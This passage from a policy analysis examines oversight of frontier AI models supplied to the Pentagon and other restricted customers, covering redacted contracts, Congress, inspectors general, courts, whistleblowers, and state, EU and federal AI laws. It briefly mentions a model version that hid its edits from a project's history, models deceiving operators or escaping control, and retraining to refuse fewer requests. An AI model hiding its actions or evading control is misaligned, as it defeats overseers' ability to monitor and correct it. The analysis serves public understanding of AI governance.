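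The final wording would also leave much open. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none, which is possible but goes further than the text. The clause sets no number and does not distinguish between good and bad refusals. Suppose military users send 10,000 proper requests, of which the model refuses 300, and 20 improper ones, of which it refuses 15. If OpenAI cut refusals of proper requests to 30 and changed nothing else, the overall refusal rate would be about 0.45%. If it also trained the model to stop refusing improper requests, the rate would be about 0.30%. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would hardly notice the difference, although in the second case the model would help with every improper request.

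Asking for fewer refusals is not unusual, and Anthropic advertised the same feature of Claude Gov. Outsiders would need to know which refusals OpenAI reduced and how it tested the result. The amendment of 27 February has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government redacted all of that section's text. The absence of one phrase from the contract is therefore weak evidence of how the model on the classified network behaves.

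### Military secrets and company secrets

The Pentagon cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as its reasons for redacting the new deliverables in the amended contracts. Only the government can release classified information, and a company that published it would probably break the law. But corporate confidentiality protects the company, so the company can agree to the release of its confidential business information.

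OpenAI could publish the "System Oversight" section at any time if it is only commercially sensitive, but if it is classified, the decision belongs to the Pentagon. The Intercept does not report which reason the government gave for that section.

The government has good reasons for classifying some of what outsiders would like to know. If an enemy learned that a targeting model refuses to act whenever it sees a hospital symbol, it could paint the symbol on its ammunition trucks. Detailed test results would show where a model is weak, and publishing where engineers are posted could endanger them. These reasons are much less convincing for basic procedural facts, such as whether anyone tested the model for deception or which official can order the model's removal.

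Companies want to protect prices, staffing plans and unreleased models from rivals bidding for the same work. A developer that explained exactly how its classifiers work would also help people evade them. The Pentagon, like any buyer, has a bargaining interest in secrecy that is unrelated to national security, because once a concession to one supplier is public, the others will ask for it.

Commercial secrecy can also keep information from the Pentagon itself. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, doubts that the department always has the data it needs to examine and monitor proprietary systems. For example, an officer with clearance for every mission may still not know what data a developer used to train the model.

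Agencies do not always decide carefully what to withhold. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes how the Air Force Research Laboratory released page after page of blacked-out text and refused to explain research it had paid for from a company that supplies generative AI to other military offices. In 2024, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained why an exemption for critical infrastructure let it withhold 5,000 pages about its use of AI (Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024)). But the judge denied both sides' motions without ordering the pages released, so the journalist who had requested them had to keep waiting.

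Outsiders can also check public purchasing records, which costs less than a lawsuit, but the records have gaps. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that officials deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, citing national security exceptions in the purchasing rules. He also found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training" that only people with an account on the government's procurement site could see.

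Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that this contract was active when OpenAI said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services. The contract was technically consistent with that statement because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. However, Cyber Command works closely with the NSA, and the two have shared a commander. The contract had also brought OpenAI more than the $2 million that the Pentagon had by then committed under OpenAI's prototype agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling.

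The Pentagon made the 2025 awards as "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the ordinary purchasing rules. An expert quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) says these cut red tape but are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Less red tape is an advantage for fast-moving software, but the agreements have another drawback if they also contain the main rules on how the military may use a model. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, calls this "regulation by contract" in George Washington University's *The Pentagon’s AI Contracts* (2026). The public can read statutes and regulations but may not know what rules a redacted contract contains.

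### Congress

Several kinds of overseers can see material that journalists cannot. The table only outlines their powers, because the details depend on the agency and the subject.

| Overseer | What it may see | Whom it may tell | Has it examined a frontier model deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified records and briefings, if the agency provides them or the committee compels it | Colleagues with access; the public only in unclassified form | Senators have asked about contracts and safeguards; it is unclear whether any committee has studied a model in use |
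| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, unless the Secretary stops an inquiry on security grounds | The Secretary, Congress and, in redacted form, the public | Unclear |
| Government Accountability Office | Agency records and some company records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Congress and, in unclassified form, the public | Unclear |
| Courts | What the parties file, including secret evidence | The public, except for sealed material | Partly: the California court described how Claude Gov operates |
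| Staff with clearances | What their work requires | Inspectors general and committees, through approved channels | Unclear |

In a letter of 6 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for the full text of the Pentagon's eight agreements for classified networks, counting Oracle's, by 20 July (Warren, 2026). She wrote that despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the agreements beyond saying that they allow "lawful operational use".

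Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon whether the eight companies had the same terms, whether any had been offered narrower language than Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts themselves, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). It is unclear whether she got any answers.

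A letter from one senator has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of its chair or a majority, and Warren was in the minority on the responsible committee. Two months after her letter, The Intercept published parts of OpenAI's classified agreement that it had obtained by suing. The lawsuit produced more public information than Warren's letter, though the Pentagon may have told the committee more in private.

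Secret briefings limit what senators can tell voters. A senator who learned in a closed session that a model often invented facts could press officials to fix it and try to withhold money from the programme. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the Senate could punish a senator who revealed classified details there. Voters might therefore see only an unexplained change in a budget.

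Democratic lawmakers have also written to defence officials about how the military uses AI in practice. They fear that the Pentagon has prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations (Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). An inquiry into specific errors would be more useful than another exchange about contract terms, because investigators could compare the model's output with what happened afterwards.

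### Inspectors general and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general is well placed to carry out such an inquiry because the office is inside the department, has staff with security clearances and can demand records without first proving a breach of law. The Secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told.

The office's May 2026 evaluation of the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, which the department published with redactions, shows that the office can examine sensitive military work and still give the public a version of its findings. Crow, Warren and colleagues cited the evaluation when they wrote to Hegseth. It did not cover a frontier model, but a similar report on Claude or ChatGPT could give the number of faults users had reported and the number the Pentagon had passed on, without describing any missions.

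The office's independence is in some doubt. President Trump removed the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, and Warren warned that this could open the door to "an unprecedented politicization" of the department (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Warns Hegseth Against Going After Former Joint Chiefs Chairman General Milley*). Members of Congress still bring complaints to his successor, Platte Moring. In August they wrote to him about $3.2 billion in government awards to companies with ties to the president's sons (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). That complaint is about who receives the money, so investigating it would not necessarily show whether any AI models involved were well tested.

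The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and does not answer to the Secretary. Federal law generally requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the company's records as well as the agency's. GAO could use this access to compare an AI developer's test results with the faults that military users later reported. The law exempts companies that had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which might have included some AI developers in 2025.

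To check a claim that the government version of a model is as safe as the public one, auditors would need access to documents, people who can design tests, and permission to run those tests on the installed model. CAISI has more expertise in test design than an ordinary audit office, so a joint review would make sense.

### Courts

The public has learned more about a classified deployment from the litigation over Anthropic's designation than from any other route so far. The two sides had opposite interests, and each could contradict the other under oath. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also reviewed the administrative record, the set of documents meant to justify the designation, and called it "slim".

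A court examines only what it needs to decide a case. Nobody asked Judge Lin to rule on whether Claude Gov deceives its users or gives dangerous advice, so she had no reason to look at test scores. A court also needs a dispute to decide. OpenAI and the Pentagon agree, at least in public, so neither is likely to sue and expose the terms on oversight.

Other people have trouble bringing a case. Someone who suspects that the military has used a model to compile a file on them usually has to show that it happened. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Suing for records avoids this problem, because the person asking does not have to show any harm beyond the refusal. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2024 for records on the NSA's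 use of AI and its effects on Americans' rights (ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024)). But the agency can black out what it considers secret, and judges rarely overrule it on national security.

### Employees with clearances

People who work with the model every day are the most likely to notice a fault. Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a combatant command finds that the model invents map coordinates when two intelligence reports conflict. The engineer can tell the officers there and other cleared OpenAI staff who need to know. If nobody acts, the engineer can go to the inspector general or, through approved channels, to a congressional committee. Giving the classified details to a journalist would probably be a crime.

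Daniel Kokotajlo could speak publicly about the GPT-4 test in India because it was a commercial trial, but a cleared employee who learned of a similar test on a classified network could not do the same.

Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to the right officials. The protection is less clear for staff of a company with a prototype agreement, which is legally different from an ordinary procurement contract. Other rules apply to intelligence agencies. An engineer who loses a security clearance also loses the job that depends on it, and may find it hard to prove that the loss was a reprisal.

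These channels are also poorly suited to the faults of AI models, because they exist mainly for reporting illegal acts, waste and serious danger. A model that is slightly overconfident in its summaries may not fit any of these categories until someone has been hurt, and an engineer may reasonably hesitate to accuse anyone over it. For such faults, a routine way of reporting errors would be more useful than whistleblower protection.

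A duty to report unlawful use would help more than a right to report it. According to Capitol Releases (2026), a group of senators asked AI companies in the spring what responsibility they would have to notify Congress if the Pentagon used their products unlawfully, and requested replies by 3 April. The clauses OpenAI has published do not include a duty to report. A contract could require the developer's cleared staff to send serious alerts to the inspector general as well as to the unit concerned. The details would stay secret, but the unit that caused the alert could no longer decide alone how to respond.

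## What AI laws require of deployments that are not public

A duty to report on a restricted deployment can come from law as well as from contracts. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union apply to some releases that the public never sees. The US federal government has rules on its own use of AI, but they bind agencies more than developers, and several make exceptions for secret work.

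### What California counts as deployment

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed that computing threshold so far.

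AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy documents, defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving one customer access therefore counts as deployment, even if the public has none. The definition excludes access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception covers a test by METR or CAISI, but probably not a company's use of the model to repair its own software, even if the company also sends back comments.

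It can be hard to tell whether early access counts as evaluation or deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The card was on time if those partners were mainly evaluating the model, but late if they were mainly using it to fix their own code. Anthropic could reasonably call the early weeks a trial, but other developers could use the same label for months of ordinary work.

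A system card can serve as the report. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so it can leave out terms specific to one customer. It doesn't have to name its customers or say how many it has.

A "substantially modified version" of a model needs a new report, but each developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer could conclude that a variant with fewer refusals is not substantially modified.

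SB 53 makes the frameworks more binding. A large developer must publish one and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law leaves most of the content to the developer, so Google DeepMind can keep its exception for low-risk external deployments. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

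### Internal use and serious incidents

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the office keeps these confidential. There is no similar confidential channel for restricted deployments to outside customers. The state learns about those from the same published report as everyone else, so it may learn nothing about a deployment that is too secret for a public report.

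Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm:

- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
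- Deception by a model, outside a test meant to provoke it, that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The early version of Mythos Preview that hid its edits from a project's history might meet the first half of the deception clause but probably not the second.

The deception clause suits classified work poorly because it covers only deception "against the frontier developer". It would not apply if a model misled an intelligence officer about what it had done. The 15-day period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic could discover very little about Claude Gov on the Pentagon's networks.

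Customers and hosts generally have no duty to report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's law, which is similar to California's, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. A bank could therefore see a model cause a serious incident without having to tell the state. California accepts reports from the public, so one of the bank's engineers could send one.

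### Secrecy and federal contracts

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives state officials no routine right to read that text.

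"Lawful activity of the federal government" does not count as a catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess the danger that a lawful military strike planned with its model will kill more than 50 people. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers a model that escapes its operators' control during a lawful operation, because the escape itself is not something the government does.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A contract that forbids any mention of the model probably does strictly conflict, but one that makes only the missions secret does not, because the developer can still publish a redacted report on the model. Since the developer and the federal body write the contract, they can create a conflict that releases the developer from its duty to publish.

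If an employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical incidents tells a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for it. An inspector general presumably counts as a federal authority. This protection might not cover an engineer who only helps a military unit use a model, although California's general whistleblower law may still apply.

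### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follow California's law. The table draws on the text of both acts and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
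| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Access that is not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Also mainly for researching the model |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
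| Gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

Illinois's extra word, "researching", makes little difference to ordinary customers. The research has to be about the model, so providing the model to a drug company that uses it to study proteins still counts as deployment.

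The contract clause missing from the New York and Illinois laws could matter more. Federal law overrides state law, and all three states allow redactions that federal law requires, so New York cannot make a developer publish classified facts. But a promise of confidentiality in a contract is not automatically federal law. A developer that had agreed only by contract not to discuss a government variant would have a weaker excuse in New York or Illinois than in California. Courts would have to settle how much weaker. New York's law also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

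The Illinois audit is the most useful addition. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer published and other material reasonably necessary for the audit. For national security and other reasons, the developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

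An auditor could check, for example, whether the developer ran the tests its framework requires on a retrained government model. Illinois cannot give the auditor a security clearance, so the auditor could not see classified records without federal permission. But a developer often trains and tests such a model before it enters a classified network, and those records may not all be classified.

### The European Union's market test

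Under the EU AI Act, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A private release to one European company can therefore count as placing on the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example.

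Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

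Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. According to the Act's recitals, a provider who sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must still comply with the Act. An army's military use of a system stays outside the Act, even if the system was built for civilian purposes. If a hospital or the police later use a system built for defence, that use falls within the Act, because the exclusion does not cover civilian use or law enforcement.

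The EU AI Act's exclusion for exclusively military use refers to AI systems, meaning complete products, and not to general-purpose models, which have their own chapter, so its effect on models is less clear. If a developer supplies the same model to a European bank and a European defence ministry, its duties for the model clearly continue because it supplies the bank. If it retrains the model for the ministry alone, it could argue that the variant is a purely military product outside EU law. But the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so the developer may still have to account for the variant when it assesses the model's risks. The general protection of national governments' powers over national security makes the Commission unlikely to get to inspect the ministry's use.

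The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, lists staged access as one possible safety measure. A developer might start with vetted users and widen access as it learns from monitoring. Under the code's safety chapter, the developer should still give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market, even if few customers can use the model. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

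The code also asks developers to tell customers how to report serious incidents and to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers. These measures are better than waiting for incidents to come to light, especially when the developer cannot see a customer's prompts. They would help little on a classified network, where customers may not be allowed to use the reporting channel.

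### Federal rules for agencies

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which President Biden issued in October 2024, set the first detailed policy on AI in national security. A companion framework barred agencies from, for example, using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights or to remove human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also barred them from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight.

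It is unclear how much of this still applies, because President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that it replaced the 2024 memorandum, and FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that it revoked "certain provisions". Neither description makes clear what happened to the companion list. Some of the listed uses would be illegal anyway, so the uncertainty matters most for rules with no other legal basis, such as the one on casualty estimates.

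The White House says in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that the new policy will keep AI systems "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

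The Next Web reports that the new memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling systems that the military depends on. The ban is understandable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but developers also withdraw models in response to dangerous faults. If OpenAI found that a model on a classified network was deceiving its users, it might have to persuade the Pentagon to switch the model off.

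The White House budget office has separate rules for federal agencies' use of AI, revised in April 2025. For uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies must test the AI beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep humans responsible. These rules do not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) lists the main categories of such systems as intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, and weapons.

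The exemption depends on the system, so Claude is exempt in an intelligence database but not at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GenAI.mil is a Pentagon service, but parts of it may come under the ordinary rules, because staff use ChatGPT Mil there mostly for administration and logistics, and the legal definition of an exempt system leaves out some routine business systems.

For weapons, the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but some need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. There are exemptions, including for certain supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against a sudden mass attack. A model that only summarises intelligence for an analyst is not a weapon system, so the directive's tests for weapons do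 not apply to it.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, Congress required it to report any changes within 30 days. A year later, Congress asked for regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In the act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common way of doing so. That team could do much of the testing that state laws cannot require and developers cannot do. But none of these provisions requires the Pentagon to publish results for a frontier model or to tell the developer about faults.

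### Whether the White House accord reaches government use

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

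The accord's signatories agreed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted text does not mention or exempt government customers. Read plainly, "deployment" includes a model on a classified network, but the accord gives a company no right to access that network. The accord probably does cover the development and testing of government versions, which a company can control.

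Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord does not bind some of the companies that host models for agencies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio said the accord may pay too little attention to what happens once a system is running inside an agency. Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure wanted auditors to see records of what models did after deployment. Both work for companies that sell products for such problems, but they are right about this gap in the accord.

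A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The deadline would fall around the start of February 2027.

### One model, three releases

Suppose in 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force, a large developer in San Francisco has a new model that the public cannot use. It first gives the model to 40 companies, some of them European, for their ordinary work. It then supplies the same version to a bank with offices in New York and Frankfurt, under a contract for plain zero data retention. Finally, it retrains the model to refuse fewer requests and delivers it to an American intelligence agency for a classified network. The table assumes the laws have not changed and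 the developer has signed the EU code and the White House accord.

| Duty | 40 companies | Bank | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report under state laws | Yes | No new report for the same version | Doubtful: depends on the retraining, the contract and secrecy |
| Following the developer's own framework | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless the federal contract conflicts |
| Reporting serious incidents to states | Yes | Yes, but the developer may not notice them | Doubtful: the developer may see nothing |
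| Illinois audit | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for anything classified |
| EU duties for the model | Yes | Yes | No, for use only by the American agency |
| Budget office's rules on AI use | No | No | No, if part of a national security system |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Probably for development; doubtful for use |

The release to 40 companies is the simplest case. The developer cannot avoid the state report by calling the release private. Before the companies get access, the developer might also take part in the voluntary 30-day government review under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. If it does, officials may help choose the early customers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could expand or narrow this review without public notice because its benchmark is classified.

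In the bank's case, the developer can formally comply with most of the rules and still know little about misuse. None of the three state laws requires it to store prompts, and without stored prompts it may never discover an incident it would have to report. Zero retention could become a legal problem if the developer's framework promises monitoring that depends on stored text. The developer would then need a substitute, such as logs the bank keeps, or an explicit exception in the framework.

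The agency's version raises the most doubts. Under the state laws, the computing power used for the original training still counts, so retraining does not take the model below the 10²⁶ threshold. The laws do not define "third party", but the agency is one in the ordinary sense. The developer would then decide whether fewer refusals amount to a substantial modification. If they do, the developer must provide a report in California unless the contract strictly conflicts with that duty. New York's law may not apply if nobody develops or runs the variant there, and it is also uncertain whether Illinois's law covers a model used only on a federal network outside Illinois.

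A heavily redacted report could still be useful. Without revealing a mission, the developer might state that it had supplied a retrained version to a federal customer, which of its standard tests it had repeated, whether an outside evaluator took part, and why it had withheld the scores. Anthropic did not have to produce such a report when the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, because SB 53 was not yet in force. A new or substantially modified version delivered since January 2026 could require one if the model is large enough and no federal contract conflicts with the requirement.
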